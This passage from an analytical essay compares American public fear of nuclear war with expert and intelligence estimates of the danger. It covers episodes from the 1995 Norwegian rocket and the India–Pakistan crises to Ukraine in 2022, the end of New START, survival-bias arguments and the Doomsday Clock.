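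Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. They had motives to do so, because the war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak and the officers in charge of missile warning were resisting a takeover by another branch of the armed forces. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, thinks the alarm reached the briefcase automatically but apparently did not reach the crews at the missile bases.

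The danger depended on what Yeltsin could have done with the briefcase. According to Podvig, the Russian system is not designed to respond to a single missile, and the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. If that is right, Pry's judgement is badly exaggerated. But PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out that Russia has never officially disclosed the details, and officers who ran the system had reason to defend it. The rocket was still probably less dangerous than Petrov's alarm, because it came when relations were good. In January 1999 Norway launched another research rocket, and Russia's missile forces treated it as routine, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* (1999).

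American students worried less about nuclear war in the spring of 1995 than in any other year from 1984 to 1996. Yeltsin's announcement was public, but the most alarming American accounts appeared only three or four years later.

### Kargil and the standoff of 2001–02

In May 1999 Indian intelligence found Pakistani troops and militants on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. India fought to drive them out. Lewis and Aghlani include the war in their list of near uses of nuclear weapons and credit President Clinton's mediation with ending it.

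Participants disagree about whether Pakistan prepared its nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide who attended Clinton's talks with Pakistan's prime minister, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that it was doing so. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army, denied this in his memoirs and wrote that the weapons were not yet operational. Musharraf had planned the Kargil operation, so he had reason to play down its dangers, but the intelligence Riedel described remains secret.

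The second crisis began in December 2001, when gunmen attacked India's parliament and both countries massed troops on the border. It peaked in May 2002 after another attack, in Jammu. India had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, refused to make the same promise and said that having such weapons "obviously implies they will be used under some circumstances". Tension eased after the American envoy Richard Armitage announced Musharraf's pledge to act against terrorist groups.

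Musharraf told a Japanese newspaper in 2017 that he had lost sleep over whether to use nuclear weapons in 2002. He also said that neither side had mounted warheads on its missiles, which would have taken a day or two. A false alarm was therefore much less likely to cause a war within minutes than one between the superpowers. The greater danger was that India would invade and Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if it started losing. Pakistan also had an interest in sounding reckless, since that gave Washington a reason to restrain India.

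Americans had anticipated this danger, at least in general terms, when they told Gallup in 1998 that other countries would probably use nuclear weapons. The crises had little visible effect on the New Mexico surveys, in which the average rating of how the Soviet breakup had affected the chance of nuclear use between any two countries was 4.7 in 1999, 4.6 in 2001 and 4.5 in 2003. But a question about the Soviet breakup is a poor measure of fear of a war over Kashmir, where India and Pakistan fought again in 2025.

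### North Korea in 2017

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, exchanged threats with President Trump. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) cites a *New York Times* article from that November in which security experts put the chance of war, nuclear or not, between 15% and 50%. If we assume, only for illustration, that one in five such wars would have turned nuclear, the chance of nuclear use would have been between 3% and 10%.

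Even the experts who took the danger seriously therefore gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than three. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Defence Secretary James Mattis slept in his clothes in case of a missile alert. Others thought the threats were bluster, and in 2018 the two leaders met for talks. Most official records are still closed, so it is too early to say who was right.

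Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, but the level of concern varied by age. *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (Lytle and Karl, 2020) cites a 2017 poll in which 78% of Americans aged 50 and over were very concerned about North Korea's nuclear weapons, compared with 42% of those under 30. In the paper's own two surveys, conducted in the spring and summer of 2018, people put the chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at 44% on average, though most had given the subject little thought.

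A 44% chance over forty years is about 1.4% a year, which is between the Pittsburgh and Chicago answers of the early 1980s. Americans probably didn't think the danger was the same as under Reagan and Andropov, though. The most common answer was exactly 50, labelled "equally likely as unlikely" on the survey, so many people may have meant that they had no idea. "Affected by a nuclear attack" could also include terrorism.

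Younger people gave higher odds, although they were less concerned about North Korea. Lytle and Karl's model predicts an answer of 50% for an 18-year-old and 33% for an 80-year-old. But if the 18-year-old expects to live another sixty years and the 80-year-old another ten, the younger person's answer implies a yearly chance of about 1.2% and the older person's about 4%.

### Hawaii's false alarm

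At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter and added, "This is not a drill." Officials corrected the mistake on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send a second message to phones because they thought they needed federal approval to cancel the alert.

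Researchers had an unusual chance here to study people who believed that a nuclear attack was minutes away. Gissing and Avci analysed media interviews with 207 of them. Fear was the most common emotion, mentioned by 51. Another 21 described panic, and 13 said they had been calm. Thirty-six said they had believed the warning because of the tension with North Korea.

About two thirds of Gissing and Avci's 207 people (136) took some protective action, which for many meant calling relatives or packing supplies. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey of residents in which most did not seek shelter immediately but first looked for more information. The results differ partly because Gissing and Avci counted more than sheltering, and perhaps also because reporters preferred people with dramatic stories. In both studies, people mostly tried to do something useful. Only 16 of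 Gissing and Avci's 207 said they had done nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing would help.

The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver examined 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people to measure how long fear lasted after Hawaii's false missile alert. Warren (2019), in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*, reports that the share of tweets containing words such as "afraid" jumped from about 3% to 8% on the day of the alert and took two days to settle. Anxiety kept rising until the official all-clear, although a real missile would have struck within about 15 minutes. According to University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert*, some people did not know whether to believe the earlier corrections.

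People whose earlier tweets had contained no anxious words took 41 hours to settle, while a moderately anxious group took 23. The most anxious group used fewer anxious words after the alert than before. Jones and Silver suggest that thinking they might die may have put these people's other troubles in perspective. A simpler explanation is that people selected for unusually anxious tweets will tend to tweet less anxiously later just by chance, while people who had used no anxious words could only use more. Twitter users also don't represent the public, and a tweet about the alert might contain the word "afraid" even if its writer was no longer afraid.

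In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) found that some people had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress. Others were mainly angry with the officials responsible, and some no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency.

The episode is also evidence against the theory of psychic numbing. If decades of nuclear threat had numbed people, a text message should not have frightened them so quickly. Their reaction fits better with Fiske's view that people rarely worry about nuclear war because they rarely think about it.

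### Was the public right to relax?

The decline in fear after 1986 matched a decline in the danger of a war between the superpowers. It is less certain that the overall danger of nuclear war also fell. Suppose the yearly chance of a superpower war dropped from 1% to 0.2%, while the chance of a nuclear war in South Asia or Korea rose from almost nothing to 0.5%. The yearly chance of a nuclear war somewhere would have fallen only from 1% to 0.7%. But if a regional war killed a twentieth as many people as a superpower war, expected deaths would have dropped by more than three quarters.

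These numbers are invented, but they show why the answer depends on where people lived. Most Americans had good reason to feel safer. People in India and Pakistan faced a danger that had barely existed in the early 1980s, and American polls don't measure whether they feared it.

Americans had less reason to stop thinking about Russia's weapons. The world still had 14,485 warheads in early 2018, according to Federation of American Scientists figures quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. Russia and the United States held most of them, and each had enough to destroy the other. The public's calm depended mainly on good relations between the two countries, and those relations could break down much faster than either country could dismantle its arsenal.

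## 2022–2026: Ukraine and after

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and a few days later President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. That March, 69% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war. Fear eased over the summer as the war got less news coverage, then rose again in October, according to The Hill's *Americans’ nuclear fears surge to highest levels since Cold War*. By then Ukrainian troops were driving the Russians back, and Putin had threatened to use every weapon he had if anyone endangered Russian territory.

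The best-known poll from that October is less alarming than the headlines about it. Ipsos (2022) surveyed 1,005 adults for Reuters on 4 and 5 October, and 58% agreed with the statement "I am afraid we are headed toward nuclear war with Russia". Only 14% agreed strongly, and 44% chose "tend to agree". Some people agree with statements they would never have volunteered, and the published answers include no "don't know".

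Ipsos had not asked the question before, so the 58% can't show that fear had risen. The Hill's account of the rise relies largely on the impressions of pollsters and scholars. On some questions that Ipsos did repeat, worry fell between March and October, from 54% to 47% about American troops in Europe and from 70% to 64% about the Ukrainian people. People may have been getting used to the war while growing more afraid that it would turn nuclear.

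Polls also found more worry about prices than about nuclear war. In the October poll, 58% worried a great deal or a fair amount about the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, compared with 74% for fuel prices. Ipsos had asked Americans for their top three worries since 2017, and the share naming nuclear conflict had never passed 21%. In another survey that spring, 69% thought they might be seeing the start of a third world war, yet the same people were more worried about the cost of groceries. Fiske found much the same combination of high expectation and modest worry in the early 1980s.

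### The intelligence estimate of autumn 2022

American officials did not give odds at the time, but CNN's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon* reports that they thought Russian nuclear use was perhaps likelier than at any point since the invasion, though still not probable. On 6 October, the day after the Ipsos poll ended, President Biden said the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. Fortune (2022) noted that it was unclear whether he had a new assessment in mind.

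Bob Woodward's 2024 book *War*, as summarised in the Associated Press article *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, describes a new US intelligence assessment from late September 2022. In Woodward's account, American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the southern city of Kherson. Earlier estimates had been 5% and 10%.

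The *New York Times* reporter David Sanger had published a somewhat different version that March, in *Biden's Armageddon Moment*. He wrote that the CIA warned the likelihood of nuclear use might reach 50% or more in a "singular scenario", in which Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and looked ready to retake Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) also ties the estimate to Crimea but makes it "up to" 50%. The accounts disagree about what would have triggered nuclear use and whether 50% was the minimum or the maximum, but they agree that the figure depended on a Russian military disaster that had not yet happened.

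The main evidence was intercepted Russian conversations. Sanger writes that one of the most senior Russian commanders was discussing the logistics of detonating a nuclear weapon on the battlefield, but an official quoted in Sciutto's *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* referred to "lower levels of the Russian system". The Americans never saw Russia getting its nuclear forces ready, but they were not sure they would notice if it moved only one or two small weapons. They were also alarmed when Russia accused Ukraine of planning to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb", because Moscow might have been preparing an excuse for a nuclear strike.

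In December 2022, *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reported that American officials were divided over an analysis of the Russian discussions. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) attributes the heightened alarm only to "parts of the US administration" and finds too little verifiable evidence to settle why Russia held back. An unnamed official confirmed to Associated Press that intelligence reports had described growing signs of possible nuclear use, but this does not confirm the 50% figure.

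Putin has denied that he considered using nuclear weapons when his army had to leave Kherson. His denial is weak evidence, since he had reason to calm foreign governments that his threats had angered. Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, gives a better reason to doubt that he considered it: Russia has been cautious about steps such as taking warheads out of storage and pairing them with missiles. The intercepted talk might also have been partly meant for the Americans to hear, because the United States had overheard Russian commanders before the invasion and publicised what it knew.

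William Burns, CIA director at the time, still thought in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk", NBC Boston reported. Perkovich agrees. He examines Voice of America's claim that Russia issued 135 nuclear threats between the invasion and the end of 2024, and finds only one that deserved to be taken seriously, in September and October 2022.

### Setting the estimate beside the polls

The 50% estimate and the 58% in the Ipsos poll come from almost the same weeks. The estimate was the probability that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon in Ukraine if its army collapsed, whereas the poll measured the share of people who feared a nuclear war between Russia and the United States.

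To get from the estimate to an overall chance of nuclear use, we also need to know how likely the collapse was. Suppose officials gave it one chance in five, and thought there was a 2% chance of nuclear use if the Russian lines held. The overall chance would have been

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%

If one in ten such uses had then led to nuclear war between the two countries, the chance of that war would have been a little over 1%. All of these numbers except the 50% are invented, but they show how officials could believe the secret estimate and still honestly tell reporters that nuclear use was not probable.

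The estimate can't be checked against what happened, either. Russia pulled its troops out of Kherson in November before Ukraine could surround them, and Ukrainian forces did not reach Crimea. The 50% applied to a situation that never arose, so the absence of a nuclear strike is hardly evidence that the estimate was too high.

As far as the polls can show, the public was frightened at the right time. People could learn of the danger without the intercepts, because Putin had made his threat in a televised speech. Ukraine's military intelligence also publicly called the danger "very high", as Mellor (2022) reported on 30 September in *Probability of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons is 'very high'*. In the Ipsos poll, 64% had heard at least some news of Russia saying it was prepared to use tactical nuclear weapons. The number and the details of the intercepts stayed secret for about a year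 and a half. In 1983, by contrast, nobody outside the Soviet military knew about Petrov's alarm.

Russian leaders also wanted people to be afraid, so that Western governments would send Ukraine fewer weapons. A public that reacted to every supposed threat would have been frightened almost constantly, mostly for no good reason. The fear does not seem to have changed many minds about policy. In October, 73% of Americans wanted to keep supporting Ukraine despite the threats, although support for sending weapons had fallen from 73% to 66% since April.

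Historians who spoke to a journalist in 2022 were calmer than many commentators. Of the six in History News Network's *Surveying Cold War Historians on the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, four thought the moment less dangerous than the worst of the Cold War, one thought it equally dangerous and one thought it more so. They noted that Russia had done nothing as threatening to the United States as putting missiles in Cuba, though they worried about mistakes and about how long the war might last.

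Six historians are too few to represent their profession, and the intelligence estimate was still secret. But they were mainly judging the chance of a war between Russia and NATO, which could have been low even if Russia was close to using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, was thinking of a single weapon when he said that nuclear weapons were more likely to be used in Ukraine than they had been during the Cuban missile crisis. The Biden White House reportedly considered October 2022 the most dangerous nuclear moment since that crisis, though The Jakarta Post (2024) treats this judgement with some caution.

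### India, Pakistan and the end of New START

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. After the ceasefire, President Trump said the United States had "stopped a nuclear conflict". Perkovich cites studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts who concluded that neither country had made a nuclear threat or thought the other was making one. He finds no credible nuclear threat by either country's leaders in any of their crises since 1999, including the standoff of 2002. But he examines deliberate threats and sets aside accidents. Two nuclear-armed countries that are bombing each other face some risk of escalation even if neither threatens to use nuclear weapons.

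American polls show no clear effect from the fighting. In November 2025, 76% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about Pakistan having nuclear weapons, and 54% were concerned about India having them. Both figures are higher than the shares who called those weapons a serious threat to world peace after the 1998 tests, but the wording alone could explain the difference, since it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about a country's weapons than to call them a serious threat.

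On 29 October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing without saying what kind of tests he meant, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. YouGov began its November survey the next day. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* points out that this left the two arsenals without limits for the first time in fifty years. The table includes two polls of voters, one reported in Mahoning Matters' *Are Americans worried about Russia using nuclear weapons?* (2025) and the other in Issues & Insights' *As U.S.-Russia Nuke Deal Expires, 2/3 Of U.S. Voters ‘Concerned’* (2026).

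| Date | Asked of | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Adults | Concerned about personally experiencing nuclear war | 69% |
| October 2022 | Adults | Afraid "we are headed toward nuclear war with Russia" | 58% |
| June 2025 | Voters | Concerned that Russia might use nuclear weapons | 64% |
| November 2025 | Adults | Concerned about personally experiencing nuclear war | 65% |
| February 2026 | Voters | Concerned about nuclear war | About two thirds |

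Only the two YouGov results can be compared directly, and the four-point gap between them could be chance. Concern was therefore about as high in late 2025 as just after the invasion. It did not jump after Trump's testing order, and it looks much the same in the month New START expired, although that poll used a different question and a different group.

This steadiness is partly reasonable. The end of a treaty allows both countries to build more weapons, which could make a war worse, but it does not start a crisis. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for at least another year. Steady concern between 2022 and 2025 is harder to defend, because the danger in Ukraine had fallen. Officials told Sciutto that they had become less worried about imminent nuclear use once the front settled into a relative stalemate. A yes-or-no question may miss most changes in the level of concern, since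 someone who is somewhat concerned in a quiet month will give the same answer in a terrifying one.

In a poll reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*, 91% of registered voters wanted a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the treaty's limits. The Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, helped commission the poll, but the result is unsurprising because mutual limits were already popular in the early 1980s. Because this support has been so broad for so long, it is a poor guide to how much people fear nuclear war.

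In the early 1980s, Europeans expected a world war less than Americans did, but they have since grown more worried and the gap has closed. In 2025 YouGov asked people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States whether a world war was likely within five to ten years. Between 41% and 55% in each country said yes, including 45% of Americans, according to Global News. Most people in each country thought such a war would be nuclear. The war in Ukraine plausibly explains why the gap closed.

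### Public and expert odds

In YouGov's November 2025 survey, 46% of Americans thought it likely that the United States would get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37% thought it unlikely. When Gallup asked nearly the same question, the share who thought it likely was 48% in 1982, 28% in 1991 and 37% in 1998. YouGov's respondents answered online and more of them were undecided, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, expectations of nuclear war seem to have returned to about their level in 1982, when the freeze movement held mass demonstrations, but this time there were no comparable protests.

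Hellman's later work allows a rough check on these answers. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) put the pre-invasion risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. A risk of 10% a year seemed too high, because we would have expected six such wars in the previous sixty years, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 400. At 0.1% a year, the world could expect to last a thousand years. That seemed too optimistic, because it would have to survive ten to twenty crises like the Cuban one in that time, and Hellman thinks each would carry a risk above 10%.

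The argument against 10% relies on counting past wars, which Baum and colleagues warned can mislead survivors. The argument against 0.1% depends on Hellman's judgement of the Cuban crisis. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the 1962 risk at only one in 100.

Once the war in Ukraine began, Hellman raised his estimate of the annual risk to about one in six, the same as one round of Russian roulette. If that was right throughout, the chance of getting through the first four years of the war was (5/6)^4, or 48%, so the absence of nuclear war is only slight evidence against his estimate. American intelligence agencies became less worried than Hellman. In late 2024, after Putin had announced looser conditions for nuclear use, they still thought that letting Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia was unlikely to lead to nuclear escalation, according to The Kyiv Independent's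 *Russia 'unlikely' to launch nuclear attack despite Putin's threats, US intelligence says*.

Hellman's peacetime rate of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years. Two years at his wartime rate followed by eight at the peacetime rate would bring the total to 36%, and it would take about four years at the wartime rate to pass 50%. Unless they expect years more of extreme danger, people who call nuclear war "likely" in the next decade, and mean better than even odds, are more pessimistic than Hellman, who is at the alarmed end of the field. But YouGov's question covered any nuclear war involving the United States, including a small one, and many people use "likely" loosely.

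Americans had better grounds for their views on whether the danger had grown. In the same survey, 52% said the chance of nuclear war was greater than ten years earlier, and 9% said it was smaller. But 71% of Democrats thought the chance had grown, compared with 37% of Republicans. The gap was smaller on whether a nuclear war was likely, with 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans saying it was. The parties were furthest apart on Trump: 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans doubted his ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. Part of the 46% probably reflects opinions of the president, although the judgement of the person who can order a launch also affects the danger.

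## Scoring the nuclear record

Since 1950, Americans' expectation of war has mostly risen and fallen with the danger. The table compares the two over eight periods. It marks a change in danger as firm if researchers who disagree about much else accept its direction, and as disputed otherwise. Researchers dispute the size of the danger in every period.

| Period | Expectation of war | Salience | Protest and culture | Danger | Severity | Did fear and danger move together? |
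|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–53 | Peaked at 76% in 1951 | No comparable poll | Little American protest | Rose (firm) | Low for Americans | Yes |
| 1954–59 | Fell to 19% in 1959 | 64% named war in 1959 | Test-ban campaign, *On the Beach* | Fell after Korea, with brief crises (disputed) | Rose steeply | Probably |
| 1960–62 | 53% in September 1961 | Foreign affairs 72% of answers in November 1962 | Rallies and Easter marches | Rose to its peak (firm) | High | Yes in 1961, unknown in October 1962 |
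| 1963–78 | 24% in 1963, few polls later | Nuclear war 2% of answers in 1969 | Movements collapsed | Fell from 1962 (firm) | Rose, above all for Americans | Yes |
| 1979–84 | 48% in 1982 | 18% in December 1983 | Freeze march, *The Day After* | Rose (disputed) | Near its peak | Probably |
| 1985–91 | Fell to 28% in 1991 | No comparable poll | Movement faded | Fell (firm) | Peaked, then fell | Yes |
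| 1992–2021 | 37% in 1998 | No comparable poll | Little protest | Fell between the superpowers, rose in Asia (disputed overall) | Fell | Unclear |
| 2022–26 | 46% in 2025 | At most 21% by October 2022 | Little protest | Rose in 2022 (firm), then eased (disputed) | Well below its peak | Yes in 2022, not afterwards |

The expectation figures up to 1963 are for a world war within five years, and the later ones are for a nuclear war within ten years, so only figures from the same series are comparable.

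Eight periods are too few for a confident score. If only "yes" and "probably" count as matches, fear and danger moved together in five of the eight. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well more than a third of the time. Counting the two mixed periods as matches raises the total to seven, and coin tosses would produce seven or more matches only about once in 28 tries. The periods also begin and end with well-known crises and thaws, which makes agreement easier to find.

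Fear tracked the likely severity of a nuclear war much less closely, especially in the 1960s, when public attention collapsed while the Soviet arsenal grew. Protest is also a poor guide to how much people expected nuclear war. That expectation was about as high in 2025 as in 1982, but the mass marches did not return.

### How long the secrets lasted

People can only respond to dangers they know about. The next table shows how long it took the public to learn of some important events and facts, and whether the later evidence raised or lowered the apparent danger.

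| Event or fact | Delay | Effect on the apparent danger |
|---|---|---|
| American alert during the Middle East war, 1973 | Hours | Mixed (disputed) |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | 1 day | Mixed (disputed) |
| NORAD false alarm, November 1979 | 2 days | Raised slightly (disputed) |
| Thule false alarm, 1960 | 14 months at most | Lowered (firm) |
| Estimate of possible Russian nuclear use, 2022 | About 18 months | Raised (disputed) |
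| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | 10 years | Raised (disputed) |
| Nixon's secret alert, 1969 | 14 years | Raised (disputed) |
| Tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, 1962 | 30 years | Raised (firm) |
| Nuclear torpedo on B-59, 1962 | 33 years | Raised (disputed) |
| Soviet air force preparations, 1983 | 37 years | Raised (disputed) |
| American first-strike plan over Berlin, 1961 | 40 years | Raised (firm) |
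| Military response to the solar storm, 1967 | 49 years | Raised (disputed) |
| The one switch that held at Goldsboro, 1961 | 52 years | Raised (disputed) |

Six of these secrets lasted 30 years or more, and four of the six date from 1961 and 1962. Americans in those years knew about the Berlin crisis, the Goldsboro crash and the missiles in Cuba, but not how close those events might have come to causing a nuclear explosion. Public fear of war was high in 1961 anyway, so secrecy probably distorted the level of fear more than its timing.

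Other cases may still be unknown. A commenter on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the US releases documents after about 25 years but other nuclear states are less open. Even when files are open, someone has to recognise a close call in them. If a secret from the 2002 standoff between India and Pakistan lasts as long as the one about Goldsboro, it will come out in 2054. The "unclear" score for 1992–2021 will therefore probably stand for a long time.

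### Thirteen near uses, or hardly any

The scores depend most on how close the known incidents came to nuclear war. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases in which they think someone nearly used nuclear weapons. They conclude that inadvertent use is more likely than most people had thought, and that individuals prevented it several times, often by disobeying their instructions.

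Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He rates the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful. Baum and colleagues cite these two works as opposite ends of the debate without choosing between them.

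The two sides were partly counting different things. Lewis and colleagues looked for misjudgement, so they left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they think both governments escalated as a deliberate hedge. They also left out weapons accidents such as Goldsboro. Their list therefore starts in October 1962, but that doesn't mean they thought the 1950s were safe.

Both sides also give credit to careful people and disagree about what that care shows. If Petrov was unusually sceptical, the world was lucky that he was on duty. If most officers would have done the same, his decision is evidence that the system works. A long run of good decisions favours the second view, but only up to a point. Suppose each of Tertrais's 49 events had a 6% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all of them would be

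0.94^49 = 4.8%

which is unlikely but not absurd. Those 49 events happened over 72 years, so a 6% risk in each would come to about 4% a year. The peaceful outcomes alone can't rule out a danger nearly that large. Tertrais's case has to rest on the details of each event, such as how many further steps a launch would have needed.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas objects to the confidence behind such judgements. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he argues that political and military leaders have long admitted that luck helped avoid nuclear war, while scholars have failed to account for it. He has since looked for evidence in archives, interviews and surveys in nine European countries, according to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, an account by the European Union, which funded the project. His argument implies that nobody has good grounds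 for calling a quiet period safe, though it does not imply any particular probability of war.

The historian Francis Gavin is more worried about exaggeration. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he writes that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war, and that American fears of new nuclear states and nuclear terrorists have grown out of proportion to the danger. One or two crude bombs would be horrific, he argues, but far less destructive than an all-out exchange between superpowers. Yet he also thinks we don't really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war, so his view is closer to Pelopidas's than his complaint about alarmism suggests.

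None of these researchers judged how well public fear tracked the danger, but their positions imply different answers. All of them wrote before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the table ends in 2021.

| Period | Lewis and colleagues | Tertrais | Pelopidas | Gavin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–61 | No cases, so no score | Fear too high | No score possible | Fear largely justified |
| 1962 | 4 cases: relief came too easily | Relief justified | Relief not justified by survival | Alarm justified |
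| 1963–78 | 1 case: right to relax, but too much | Right to relax | Calm unproven | Right to relax |
| 1979–84 | 4 cases: right to be alarmed | Fear too high | Alarm may have been right | Fear too high |
| 1985–2021 | 4 cases: right to relax, but too much | Right to relax | Calm unproven | Right to relax, but too afraid of terrorism |

After 1962, fear tracked danger well by Lewis and colleagues' count. They list one case from 1963 to 1978, four from 1979 to 1984, and four in the thirty years from 1985 until they wrote. Fear was low in the first period, high in the second, and low again in the third. Part of this pattern may reflect differences in press coverage, because newspapers reported the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within days and may not have done so for later incidents elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues also describe carelessness in the quiet years. In August 2007, an American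 bomber flew between two bases with six nuclear-armed missiles, apparently without the crew knowing.

If Tertrais is right, the danger was so low throughout that fear had little to track, and the alarm of the early 1980s was mostly a mistake. The score depends most on that period. The mixed evidence on Able Archer supports a middle position, so "probably" is still the best score for those years.

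### Why survival proves little

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman dates the start of nuclear deterrence to 1955 and compares each year since then to the toss of a coin that may be heavily weighted. Tails means a year without nuclear war, and by 2021 the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row. The table shows how likely such a run would be at different levels of danger.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 66 peaceful years |
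|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.3% | 82% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The run of years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a danger of 10% a year, but it does little to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Someone who thought those two equally likely in 1955 should have favoured the lower one by only about 65 to 35 by 2021. The difference matters because the higher figure means ten times as many wars in the long term. The record may justify even less reassurance than this, because of the bias in survivors' records that Baum and colleagues described. Pelopidas calls the scholarly version of this bias "survivability bias".

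Hellman proposes studying near misses to judge the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. He uses the supersonic airliner Concorde as an example. It had no fatal crashes before July 2000, so it looked perfectly safe. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The crash that July began with a burst tyre and a punctured tank. Engineers could have seen the danger before the crash by studying the earlier tyre failures and punctures.

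The method is harder to apply to nuclear war than to burst tyres, because submarine captains consider firing nuclear torpedoes too rarely to give a useful count. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that B-59 would have used its torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. With a sample that small, the standard 95% range for the share of officers who would agree to fire runs from about 1% to 99%. Hellman presents such figures as a first step, and Scouras argues that no single method is good enough and that analysts have to combine several.

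### The worst month

Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over those 66 years, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. That makes it about 77 times as dangerous as an average month. If the average danger was 1% a year, as he thinks, the chance of nuclear war in that month was about 6.6%, compared with less than 0.1% in an average month.

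People who took part in the crisis judged the danger very differently. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon said he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while McNamara remembered thinking he might not live out the week. If McGeorge Bundy's estimate of one in 100 was right and the rest of the period was as dangerous as Hellman thinks, the month of the crisis held less than 2% of the total risk, though it was still about 13 times as dangerous as the average month. If Kennedy meant nuclear war when he gave his lower figure of one in three, that figure would raise the month's share to more than a third.

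The share of people who told pollsters they expected war could not have risen 77-fold. If it was 20% in an average month, a rise that large would have taken it to 1,540%. People's estimates of the chance of war could rise that much, but only if pollsters asked about the next month, and Gallup asked about the next five years. At 1% a year, the chance of war over five years is about 5%. For someone who knew at the start of October 1962 that the missile crisis was coming, it was about 11%. By November it would have been back to 5%.

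A perfectly informed public would therefore have roughly doubled its estimate of the five-year odds for a few weeks, but Gallup did not ask its question during those weeks. By April 1963 the danger of the crisis had passed, so the low figure from that month is not evidence that people failed to track it. On Hellman's estimate, most of the risk lay outside the worst month, so the score depends heavily on how people responded in ordinary years.

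### The Doomsday Clock and the savings rate

Experts might judge the danger better than the public does. The best-known record of expert alarm is the Doomsday Clock. A board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now sets it once a year, consulting a group that includes eight Nobel laureates. The closer its hands are to midnight, the closer the board thinks the world is to catastrophe.

The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight through the Cuban crisis until 1963, when it moved back to twelve after the test ban treaty. Like Gallup's polls, it did not reflect the most dangerous weeks on record. It tracked the danger better over longer periods, standing at two minutes in 1953, three in 1984 and seventeen in 1991. Public expectation of war moved in roughly the same way, but this agreement is only weak evidence that either was accurate, because the experts and the public were following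 much of the same news.

The Clock's more recent settings are even harder to use. Boisvert complains in *Fear and Time* that the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight in 2015, closer than during the Cuban crisis. By then the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had added other threats, such as climate change, so the two settings don't measure the same thing. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's board moved the hands four seconds closer than the year before. On nuclear risk, it cited military operations in three regions during 2025 that could have escalated. These are real reasons for concern, but nobody can convert a four-second change into a probability.

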